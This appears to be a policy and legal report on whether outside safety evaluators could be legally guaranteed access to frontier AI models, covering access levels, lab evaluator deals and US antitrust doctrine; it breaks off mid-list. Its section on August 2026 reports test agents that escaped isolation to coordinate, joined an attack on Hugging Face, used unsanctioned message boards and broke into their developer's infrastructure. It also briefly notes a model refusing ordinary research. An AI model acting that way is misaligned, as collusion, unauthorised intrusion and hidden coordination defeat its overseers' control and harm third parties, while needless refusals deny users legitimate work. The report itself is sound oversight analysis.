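# Could external safety researchers be legally guaranteed access to frontier AI systems?

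## What access do outside safety researchers have now, and what would a legal guarantee add?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not the public can use it. A few companies, known in the field as labs, build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The labs test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. External safety researchers are people outside the labs' control who study a model's risks or try to reduce them.

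Outside safety researchers depend on the labs for access to the systems they study. A lab largely decides which outsiders see an unreleased model, for how long, and what they may publish afterwards. Law might turn that permission into an enforceable right. One candidate, in both the United States and the European Union, is antitrust law, which covers monopolies and anticompetitive conduct. Courts have occasionally ordered a monopolist to share a facility essential to its rivals. Owners of patents needed for a technical standard promise to license them on fair terms, and firms that settle antitrust cases sometimes accept a court-enforceable duty to open their systems. Legislatures have also passed laws that give certain researchers and auditors a right of access directly. How much any of this could add depends on what access researchers already have.

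### Who wants access, and for what

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay posted on an online forum in mid-2026, lists a deliberately broad range of outsiders. The list includes two evaluators of frontier models, the non-profit METR and Apollo Research, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also includes Redwood Research and FAR.AI, which develop safety techniques that labs could adopt, as well as academic groups and people building defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. It does not include rival labs or the general public. The essay leaves open whether access for three to five of these organisations would capture most of the benefit or the whole list needs it.

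Outside safety researchers want access to models for two purposes. Study access lets them examine a model, for instance to find out whether it would deceive its users. Use access lets them employ a model as a tool, for instance to write the code for a safety experiment. The essay is mainly about use access. Its author thinks that, with the best models, outsiders could direct billions of dollars' worth of AI labour towards safety. A commenter replied that study access matters about as much and requires different things, such as further training of the model, a view of its internals, and the ability to write the opening of the model's answer and see how it continues. Researchers who only want to use a model need little of that, but they do need the best version, at a price they can afford, without refusals that get in the way.

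One argument for outside study is that labs hold safety information the public cannot see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Outsiders who see such material sometimes interpret it differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have struggled to judge whether they had.

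### From the public interface to a desk inside the lab

The shallowest kind of access is the public interface, meaning the chat window or the paid programming connection that any customer can use. This is black-box access, in which the researcher sees only what goes in and what comes out. The lab also adds safeguards by training the model to refuse some requests and running filters around it. *Model access for third-parties* reported no known complaints from safety researchers about these safeguards, but several complained in the comments. One wrote that safeguards against hacking had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling untrustworthy models. Another said that Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic, blocked work on AI strategy reasonably often, although the work only involved reviewing documents and thinking things through.

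A safeguard-minimised model has its refusals and filters reduced. Testers want one because a refusal shows only that the model declined on that occasion, not whether it could have done the task. Someone who stole the model or got around its filters could use abilities that those safeguards had blocked. Labs provide these versions unevenly. According to commenters on the essay, METR had such a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for its pre-release tests, while Apollo Research had no access to a version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research.

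Fine-tuning access lets the researcher train the model on new examples, which can draw out abilities that ordinary questions miss. White-box access shows the researcher the model's internal workings, such as the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes an answer. With grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box, a researcher might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word but none of its internal workings. Researchers have begun to test how much access an audit needs, and the answer varies with the task.

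Embedded evaluators have the deepest access, working inside the lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk directly to staff. Researchers who can only use a finished model through an interface can't do any of these things.

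Labs have reasons to be wary of every level of access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, name trade secrets and privacy as the main ones, and point out that even black-box access lets a skilled user extract training data or train a cheaper copy on the model's answers. But a lab that already sells black-box access to millions of customers adds little to that risk by letting in one more evaluator. Labs have more reason to worry when evaluators can fine-tune the model or examine its internals, and most of all when they can walk around the building.

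### The gap between internal and public models

All these kinds of access are less useful if the model is old. *Model access for third-parties* lists five possible causes of a gap between insiders and outsiders, starting with the one its author expects to be worst. Labs may never release their best models, or release them late. They may apply safeguards to outsiders but not to their own staff, set prices or usage limits that outsiders cannot accept, or not let outsiders fine-tune the models. The author wrote that in late June 2026 the public could not get the strongest internal models at any price, and almost none of the listed outsiders had them either. The author guessed that public models would trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

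That sounds tolerable, and the argument that it will become intolerable depends on the shape of AI progress. Write U(T) for the factor by which the best internal model at time T speeds up research, and suppose that outsiders get each model after a delay δ. The insiders' advantage is then U(T) / U(T − δ). If U grows exponentially, this ratio is constant, so a three-month delay costs outsiders no more in 2029 than in 2026. If U grows faster than exponentially, the ratio climbs even though the delay stays the same. The essay's author illustrates this with figures for software research based on a forecasting model, the AI Futures model:

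| Date | Insiders' speed-up | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8× | about 2× | about 1.5× |
| February 2029 | 84× | 9× | 3.3× |
| May 2029 | 1,700× | 84× | 9× |

With a three-month delay, the insiders' advantage is forecast to grow from 1.4 to about 20 in eleven months. That is a steep forecast, and the author expects it to overstate the gap, since AI speeds up much of outsiders' work less than it speeds up software. Labs also have a strong reason to keep selling their best models, as one commenter objected, because their revenue depends on it. The author gave a roughly 10% chance that the mid-2026 generation would be the last on general sale, and the labs have released newer models since.

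Delays in study access do harm even if progress is steady, because a lab's staff may work with a model for months before any outsider examines it. Outsiders can get access earlier if the labs agree. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). But that was a pilot, and such arrangements don't always last. One commenter on the essay recalled that in the GPT-4 era, around 2023, outsiders could get access to the base model by sending a Slack message. Another thought that access to any unreleased model might now require government approval.

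### What OpenAI allowed in August 2026

The most detailed public account of the terms of access is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which sets out what outsiders could and could not do when OpenAI let them investigate an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with AI agents that it meant to keep apart from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

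Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They and the company agreed on seven questions, such as what instructions the agents had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July. The investigation also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies.

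The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could request data from the company's systems but could not pull it themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a high-level description of the scope and terms. It also capped verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning at thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred.

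In other respects OpenAI was generous. The original plan was for two days, but the company invited the researchers back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data. The set of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth. The company also supplied a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards minimised for some of the analysis, and about $400,000 of free computing on its models. METR took no payment and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

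Still, it fell well short of what METR considers a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks outsiders would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. In August they had the interviews and most of the transcripts. No law required even that much access. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack did not trigger the incident-reporting rules in California's law on frontier models.

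The investigators wrote in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected judgement calls they made in drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them. But investigators with a legal right of access would have had much less reason to worry about discouraging future invitations.

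### The September offers and the dispute over publication

The incident changed what the labs were willing to promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, and called on governments to require the same access at other frontier companies. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also publicly called for embedded evaluation.

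On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there were as yet no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

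More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations proposed some standards that day in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists in AI, were among the signatories. They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent. No lab should own or govern them or have other significant commercial business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find.
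- Each lab should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be free to publish their findings, their evidence and the terms of their access. A lab could redact only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Labs should not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, whether by lawsuit or by cutting off funds.
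- Access should equal that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments inside the company.

Arrangements with Accenture would struggle with the first of these, given the money both companies are putting in. The third was the most contentious. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

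*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that new evaluators need its approval for their reports until they know its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it usually removes only secret details, and that reviewers may disclose when the cuts were large. The sources were anonymous and the talks were moving fast. One source thought that Anthropic's discussions with some reviewers had already moved on by 8 October.

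A week later, Anthropic let six METR staff move in. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto their conclusions. Under the earlier terms, Anthropic could veto publication altogether. It had that right when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an internal Anthropic document in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it made no redactions.

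Anthropic did redact material under the new terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that cuts had been made and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and it did so. The public therefore knows that it cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

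How bad that is depends on how far one trusts expert judgement in this field. Cotra, one of the three August investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody should rely on it much yet, because the science of loss-of-control risk is young and has no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra also argues that safety standards cannot develop from opaque judgements. On that view, a conclusion without its evidence is worth much less than it would be from, say, a financial auditor. The open letter might not have helped, because its third condition also allows redactions to protect intellectual property.

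Meanwhile, in late September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute is a government body with its own technical staff, but it apparently could not require the companies to submit their models.

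### The five parts of a guarantee

A legal guarantee of access would have to settle five things that the labs now settle for themselves.

1. **Who holds the right.** At present Anthropic picks its evaluators. A law could give the right to any qualified researcher, to a short list of accredited bodies, or only to a public agency that sends researchers in on its behalf.
2. **Who owes the duty.** Anthropic's September commitment binds Anthropic at most. A law would have to define which companies count as labs and whether the duty covers models that they use only internally.
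3. **What the lab must give.** This means study access or use access, and a place on the scale from the public interface to embedded work.
4. **On what terms.** These include price, security, confidentiality, how soon access begins, how long it lasts, and who decides on redactions.
5. **Who enforces it.** A court, a regulator or an arbitrator needs the power to order access and to punish a lab that withholds it.

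Voluntary arrangements can do well on the third part, and METR, which has a desk at Anthropic, gets more from that arrangement than many statutes would give it. They are weakest on the first and the last. An evaluator may be able to enforce a signed contract, but the lab doesn't have to sign another when it ends. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators, and some audit bills already move in that direction. The details of the fourth part could still determine whether a legal right is useful, since a lab could admit an evaluator as the law requires and then redact the evidence.

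This report tests each branch of law with the same example. A non-profit evaluator asks a lab for access to an unreleased model with its safeguards minimised, and the lab refuses. Could the evaluator, or anyone acting for it, compel the lab to grant access?

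## Could a US court treat a frontier model as an essential facility?

A US court almost certainly would not treat a frontier model as an essential facility under the law as of December 2026. By default, US antitrust law lets a business choose its customers. The essential-facilities doctrine is an exception under which a court can order a monopolist to share something its rivals need to compete, such as the only bridges into a city. It seems closer than any other part of antitrust law to what an outside evaluator wants, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it and plaintiffs rarely win with it. It also fits frontier models poorly, mainly because several labs compete to sell them.

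### A firm may choose its customers, with exceptions

The rule dates from 1919, when the Supreme Court decided the government's case against Colgate, a soap maker prosecuted for refusing to supply dealers who undercut its prices. The Court held that the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, left a private trader free to use "independent discretion as to parties with whom he will deal". As Hovenkamp (2026) points out in *The Antitrust Law of Refusal to Deal*, this freedom applied only if the trader had no purpose "to create or maintain a monopoly". A refusal can therefore break Section 2 of the Act, which forbids monopolising a market, but a plaintiff has to show both that the firm has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power through anticompetitive conduct.

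The Supreme Court made its first major exception in 1912, before it had stated the rule. A group of railroads had bought the bridges, the ferry and the terminal yards at St Louis, so no other railroad could practically cross the Mississippi there without using their property. In the Terminal Railroad case, the Court ordered the owners to let other railroads join them, or use the crossing, on fair and equal terms. The defendants were competitors acting together, which antitrust law has always treated more harshly than one firm acting alone.

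Otter Tail was a single firm that supplied electricity to hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. Some of those towns wanted to set up municipal power systems. Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to use its lines to carry power they had bought elsewhere. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that this was monopolisation. Otter Tail already carried power for other customers, and it refused the towns to keep their retail business.

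In the third case, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and another owned the fourth. They had long sold a joint ticket for all four. The larger company demanded a bigger share of the proceeds and ended the arrangement when the smaller one refused. It then declined to sell its rival lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld a jury verdict against the larger company. By ending a profitable arrangement and turning down full-price sales, it seemed to be accepting a loss now to hurt a competitor.

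In none of these cases did the Supreme Court adopt a general test for essential facilities. The usual test comes from a lower court, the federal appeals court in Chicago. AT&T, which ran the Bell telephone monopoly, had refused to connect MCI, a young long-distance company, to the local networks its customers' calls had to pass through. In the 1983 appeal the court required four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
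2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably build its own.
3. The monopolist has refused to let the competitor use it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

Nothing on this list concerns the monopolist's reason for refusing. Nachbar (2023), in *Essential Facilities and the Law of the Hammer*, considers this the doctrine's main fault. If a plaintiff can show that a monopolist refused for anticompetitive reasons, ordinary Section 2 law is enough, so the doctrine matters only to plaintiffs who cannot show this. That makes it attractive to a safety evaluator, because a lab that turns an evaluator away may be worried about leaks or bad publicity rather than competitors.

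### What Trinko and linkLine left of the exceptions

The Supreme Court narrowed the exceptions in 2004. Verizon, the local telephone company in New York, had a duty under a 1996 telecoms statute to share its network with rivals, and it had handled their orders badly. Trinko, a law firm that bought its phone service from one of those rivals, sued under antitrust law. The Court rejected the claim and gave three reasons to be cautious about forced sharing. A firm that must share what it builds and a rival that can count on using it both have less reason to invest. Courts would have to set prices and other terms, a job they do poorly. And making competitors negotiate with each other may help them collude.

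The Court also said the older cases did not help because Verizon had never voluntarily sold rivals the services in question and did not offer them to the public. The Aspen company, by contrast, had voluntarily sold the joint ticket. Hovenkamp thinks the Court could have said only that antitrust law does not supply missing remedies for telecoms rules. He complains that the opinion instead quoted *Colgate* without its opening condition and came close to abolishing a single firm's duty to deal.

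The Court neither recognised nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine. It added that the doctrine does not apply where a state or federal agency has effective power to compel sharing and regulate its terms.

That remark creates a problem for using antitrust law and an AI statute together. If Congress let an agency order labs to admit evaluators, a lab could answer an essential-facilities claim by pointing to the agency's power. If the agency seldom used that power, an evaluator might get access by neither route, unless it could persuade a court that the power was not "effective". Congress could add a clause preserving antitrust law, but the Court held that the one in the 1996 statute preserved existing claims without creating new ones. A law that only required labs to publish safety reports would not raise this problem, since it would give no agency the power to order access.

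As Nachbar notes, the Court in *Trinko* treated the existence of a regulator as a reason to refuse to order sharing. This is odd, because Phillip Areeda, whose 1989 article is still the best-known attack on the doctrine, proposed that courts order sharing only where a regulator could supervise it. In *Otter Tail*, the government won even though a federal commission could already order some connections between power companies.

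Five years later, in *linkLine*, the Court considered firms that supply their rivals on poor terms. Independent internet providers leased lines from AT&T and competed with it for customers. They said AT&T charged them so much for the lines, and its own customers so little for internet service, that they could not make a profit. The Court held that a firm with no antitrust duty to supply a rival has no duty to offer that rival acceptable terms. The providers also could not combine two claims that failed separately into a valid one. Law360's *Duke Energy Settlement Raises Key Antitrust Questions* (2026) quotes the Court's refusal to "alchemize them into a new form of antitrust liability". A lab that is free to refuse evaluators access is therefore also free to offer them access that is late, shallow or heavily redacted.

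### Refusals to deal in the appeal courts since 2020

Lower courts have treated the question as open. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden and favours vigorous enforcement, highlights three rulings in *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026). In 2020 the Chicago appeals court rejected Comcast's argument that duty-to-deal claims "bit the dust" after *Trinko*, and revived a suit by Viamedia, an advertising firm that Comcast had shut out of the exchanges for local cable advertising. In 2023 another appeals court revived a claim that an insulation maker had threatened to stop supplying distributors who bought from a new rival. In 2024 a third ruled that a jury could consider whether Duke Energy had combined several tactics to keep out a new power company, but Duke has since settled.

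The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, matters most here because the main US labs are based in California. It is also relatively open to essential-facilities claims. According to the Network Law Review, other courts have treated *Aspen Skiing* as the only exception to the general rule, while the Ninth Circuit seems to accept essential facilities as a second exception.

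Even so, the plaintiff lost in the Ninth Circuit's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2026). AliveCor made software that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to detect atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. In 2018 Apple switched to a new algorithm, stopped sharing the old one's data with outside developers, and launched its own heart-rhythm feature. AliveCor withdrew its software because it could not get it to work reliably with the new data. Apple did not dispute on appeal that it had monopoly power over heart-rhythm apps on its watch, and it had recognised in internal discussions that changes to the old algorithm could harm competitors' features. Apple still won because its own feature did not use the old data, so the data could not be essential for competing, and because it shared with outsiders the data its feature did use. AliveCor argued that this allowed only a worse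 product. The court replied that the doctrine does not oblige a monopolist to supply whatever would help a competitor make a better one.

Nine months later, on 5 October 2026, the same court ruled the other way in lawsuits against Align, which makes clear teeth aligners and the digital scanners that measure patients' mouths. Align had worked with a rival scanner maker and, according to Hovenkamp, wanted that company's scanner to work only with Align's aligners. The rival refused, and Align ended the relationship. Dental practices and consumers sued. The Ninth Circuit revived their cases, holding that a jury should decide whether Align's stated reason for ending the relationship was a pretext. The Justice Department had argued in the case that a monopolist's business reason for refusing to deal with a rival must be "valid" and "sufficient".

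The judges also drew on a distinction that could matter for AI, between primary refusals, where a competitor wants to copy the monopolist's main technology, and secondary refusals, where it only wants to connect its own product to that technology, as the scanner maker did. Hovenkamp considers the distinction extremely important because a refusal to connect looks more like tying (making customers take one product to get another) or exclusive dealing, which courts are more willing to condemn. Some firms fear that this lets plaintiffs avoid *Trinko* by relabelling their claims. CoStar (2026), a property-data company, made that argument when it asked the Supreme Court to review another Ninth Circuit ruling. Its opponent replied that the Ninth Circuit had held no such thing, and the justices declined to hear the case in March.

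Many plaintiffs lose before a court reaches these questions. In January 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected refusal-to-deal and essential-facilities claims against Vizient, which negotiates purchases for hospitals. According to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Antitrust 2026 First Quarter Update* (2026), the plaintiff's proposed markets left out other sales channels that buyers could have used. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) reports that the app developer PhantomALERT lost an appeal against Apple in July because it had not properly defined a market.

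In most of the cases where plaintiffs got further, the defendant had ended an existing relationship or threatened to end one. None of these plaintiffs won access to something the defendant had never offered to anyone.

### The evaluator's claim, part by part

It is unclear whether a non-profit evaluator could sue a lab for refusing it access to an unreleased model with its safeguards minimised. If it could, it would first have to show that the lab is a monopolist, and the claim would probably fail at that step. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40% of the business market for AI models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, but no plausible correction would raise 40% to a monopoly share. In his 1945 opinion on the aluminium maker Alcoa,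 Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% certainly was not enough. Courts have generally refused to establish a monopoly by adding several competitors' shares together.

Market shares have also shifted. Anthropic and Google both grew dramatically over about two years, and Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks such turnover is normal in digital markets, and recalls that Nokia and BlackBerry once looked unbeatable in mobile phones. However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites the research organisation RAND's view that the market for frontier models has some features of a natural monopoly, meaning a market that a single firm can serve most cheaply. This suggests that the market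 might one day have a single seller, but not that it is a monopoly now.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the claim further. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months. One venture capitalist told an interviewer that a startup seeking his firm's money had an "80% chance" of using a Chinese open model. For most commercial buyers, a model a few months behind is a tolerable substitute, and courts define antitrust markets by what buyers would switch to. A few months could matter far more if one lab's internal models sped up its own research and widened its lead. Such a lab might become a monopolist in the legal sense, but a court would need evidence that its lead would last.

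An evaluator seeking use access could often turn to another company's model, perhaps with some loss of quality. Study access has no substitute, because a test of OpenAI's model cannot show whether Anthropic's would deceive its users. The evaluator could not build its own copy either. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) say in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* that a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and an evaluator that spent that much would still end up with a different model. The evaluator's case is therefore strongest on the second part of the test.

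The evaluator might then argue that each lab's model is a market of its own. There is some precedent for this in a 1992 Supreme Court decision, which let independent repair firms pursue a claim against Kodak for refusing to sell them parts for its copiers, even though Kodak had plenty of competition in selling copiers. Customers who had bought a Kodak machine could not easily switch, and Kodak was taking over the repair business. Like the repair firms, an evaluator needs something that only one company has. But nobody outside the lab is locked into buying evaluations of its models. The main buyer is often the lab itself, as when Anthropic engaged Accenture, and a buyer does not monopolise a market by choosing one supplier over another.

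The refusal in the test case is clear, but it may not count as a denial of access. The Ninth Circuit said in *AliveCor* that a facility must be "otherwise unavailable", and a lab would argue that the public can already use its released models. If the lab released the refused model three months later, it would argue the same about that one. The evaluator has one good answer, which is that Apple's own product worked without the data AliveCor wanted, whereas a lab's safety staff may well be testing the same version the evaluator asks for.

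Feasibility should be easier to prove because the labs have already given METR access to internal models, including, in OpenAI's case, one with its safeguards minimised. A lab could still argue that a particular evaluator's security is too weak, or that each extra copy of a model without its safeguards adds to the danger. Judges would take these arguments seriously, and under the approach in *Align* the evaluator would have to show that the lab's reason was unreasonable or a pretext. It might succeed if the lab had given similar organisations access and denied it to this evaluator only after a critical report.

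An evaluator that had access and lost it might have a better claim, based on *Aspen Skiing*. But the Aspen company gave up revenue to damage a competitor. METR pays the labs nothing, so a lab that ended its access would not be sacrificing a profit, and its motive would more likely be to avoid embarrassment than to win customers from METR. If the duty applied only after a lab had voluntarily given access, it would also give labs a reason not to grant access in the first place.

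Exclusivity is a more promising target. If a dominant lab barred its embedded evaluators from working at another lab at the same time, an idea already raised in the autumn talks, the demand would somewhat resemble Align's. The evaluator could call this a secondary refusal, since it wants to connect its tests to the model rather than build a competing one. But the labs' worry about leaks to rivals is a reasonable business reason, and the evaluator would still need to prove monopoly power.

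Even a successful lawsuit could take too long. AliveCor lost access to the data in 2018 and sued in 2021, and the appeals court ruled in January 2026. An evaluator that wants to examine a model before release has only weeks or months.

### The case for treating models as infrastructure

Some scholars think courts have made the doctrine too narrow. Brett Frischmann and Spencer Weber Waller, whose argument Nachbar summarises, would apply it more readily to infrastructure, which they define by three features. Many people can use the resource without using it up. They want it mainly for what they can produce with it. It contributes to a wide range of goods, including public goods that nobody sells. Roads, electricity grids and basic research all qualify.

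A frontier model meets the second and third conditions well. For example, it can be used to produce safety research, which is a public good because people who never pay for it still benefit from safer models. The first condition holds for the trained model, which the lab can copy at almost no cost, but not for the computers that run it, since an evaluator running large experiments takes up capacity the lab could have sold. On this account, the case for treating access as infrastructure is stronger for study access, which may need little computing, than for use access on the scale some safety researchers hope for.

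Others who call models infrastructure want a new statute. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *AI Neutrality* (2026), by Ramzanali and Rajan, proposes a rule based on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some traffic over the rest. A company that sells access to its model would have to give similarly situated customers the same access, speed, price and quality unless it had a reasonable ground not to. The report includes draft legislation for Congress.

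Its main example is Windsurf, a startup whose coding tool ran on Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off its access to Claude. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI. Brookings describes two more cases. Anthropic ended OpenAI's access in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch, and blocked xAI in January 2026. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to build competing products without its approval, and Google and OpenAI also have restrictions on developing rival models.

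Ramzanali and Wheeler compare such cut-offs with the behaviour of railroads, telegraph companies and telephone companies before the law required them to serve everyone on equal terms. They note that nine in ten startups in one 2025 intake at Y Combinator, a well-known startup programme, had built their business around AI, and that nearly all of these depended on the same three labs. The comparison is strong where a startup has designed its whole product around one model and the supplier is also its competitor, but weaker where the startup can switch suppliers quickly.

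A lab can also harm a customer without cutting off access. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect labs to do this through slower responses, more errors or delayed features, which are hard to see from outside. They would impose duties when three conditions hold: customers rely on a model and would find it hard to switch, the lab competes with them, and it can discriminate against them by means other than price. This test is easier to meet than the one from the MCI case because the model need not be indispensable. To enforce the duties, they suggest that an auditor repeatedly compare the service a lab's own products get with the service similar outside customers get, and flag, for example, a gap of more than 15% in the slowest response times over a week. A companion paper with the same main title, *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), models when a lab would profit from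 favouring its own products. It compares risks under stated assumptions and does not measure actual harm.

The Vanderbilt rule, as described in Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*, covers access that a company already offers to outsiders. An evaluator who criticised a lab could use it to resist losing an ordinary customer account. If the lab gave one evaluator a model with minimal safeguards, another with the same expertise and security might demand the same. But the rule would not help if the lab refused every evaluator, because it would be treating them all alike. Besanson and Celani's version goes further by comparing how a lab treats outsiders with how it treats its own products, and it counts delayed access to new models as possible discrimination. It would still protect companies that build applications, and a safety test is not really a competing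 application. Brookings thinks Congress is unlikely to pass any such rule in the current political climate.

Opponents return to the Supreme Court's worries in *Trinko*, the first of which is investment. Bloomberg expected Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to spend $610 billion on capital projects in 2026, and investors might commit less if rivals could use the results on equal terms. This is a serious objection to giving competitors access at a price a judge has set. It is a much weaker objection to study access for a few evaluators, who would not sell a rival model or take the lab's customers. In *AliveCor* the court worried about a competitor that relied on Apple's data to build its own product, whereas an evaluator would use its access to publish a risk report.

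The other worry, about courts setting terms, is harder to answer. A judge who ordered access to a frontier model would have to decide which version the evaluator gets, which safeguards come off, how much computing power the lab must supply, and what the evaluator may publish. Those decisions could be out of date when the next model arrived. Nachbar argues that compulsory access works only when the need for it and the meaning of "access" stay fairly stable. He notes that even telephone networks' comparatively simple duty to connect other services led to years of regulatory proceedings. He would have courts order access only as a remedy, after finding some other kind of anticompetitive conduct, as they did with Microsoft over Windows and internet browsers.

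## Does antitrust law protect people who want to study a product?

US antitrust law mostly does not protect people who want to study a product. A private plaintiff has to show harm from reduced competition. When a lab turns away an evaluator, the harm is usually that the evaluator cannot do its research and the public learns less about the model. The evaluator could therefore lose even if it proved that the lab was a monopolist and had broken the law. It might get around this by arguing that it competes with the lab in testing, that it is a customer, or that several labs agreed to shut it out. The last argument does not require proving that any one lab is a monopolist, but a cybersecurity tester tried it in 2018 without success.

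### Antitrust injury

The rule comes from a dispute over bowling alleys. Brunswick, one of the two largest US makers of bowling equipment, sold most of it on credit. When the industry slumped in the 1960s, Brunswick began taking over bowling centres that could not pay their debts, 222 of them in seven years. Three rival centres sued, arguing that the takeovers had unlawfully brought a very large company into a market of small firms. They asked for the extra profit they would have made if the failing centres had closed. A jury awarded them about $2.4 million, which the trial court tripled as the law requires.

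In *Brunswick Corp. v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat, Inc.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the award. The Court held that plaintiffs must prove antitrust injury, meaning harm "of the type the antitrust laws were intended to prevent" that results from what makes the defendant's conduct unlawful. The rivals had lost money because competition continued. They would have lost just as much if the failing centres had found new loans or small buyers, so Brunswick's size did not cause their loss.

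That comparison makes an evaluator's case harder. Suppose a lab with a monopoly refuses access because it fears an embarrassing report. A lab with 5% of the market could refuse for the same reason and harm the evaluator just as much, so a court would probably conclude that the monopoly did not cause the harm.

The evaluator's better argument is that barring independent tests can harm competition. Labs compete partly on safety, and buyers cannot compare models on safety if labs bar independent testing. A lab that hides a weakness might keep customers who would otherwise leave for a safer rival. But the harm falls on the buyers and the rival, so the evaluator still has to explain why it should be the one to sue.

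### Who may sue for damages

In *Associated General Contractors* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a union's claim that an association of building contractors had pressed landowners and other builders to give work to non-union firms. Courts deciding whether someone may sue for damages now weigh factors drawn from that case:

- whether the violation caused the harm, and whether the defendant intended it
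- whether antitrust law exists to prevent that type of harm
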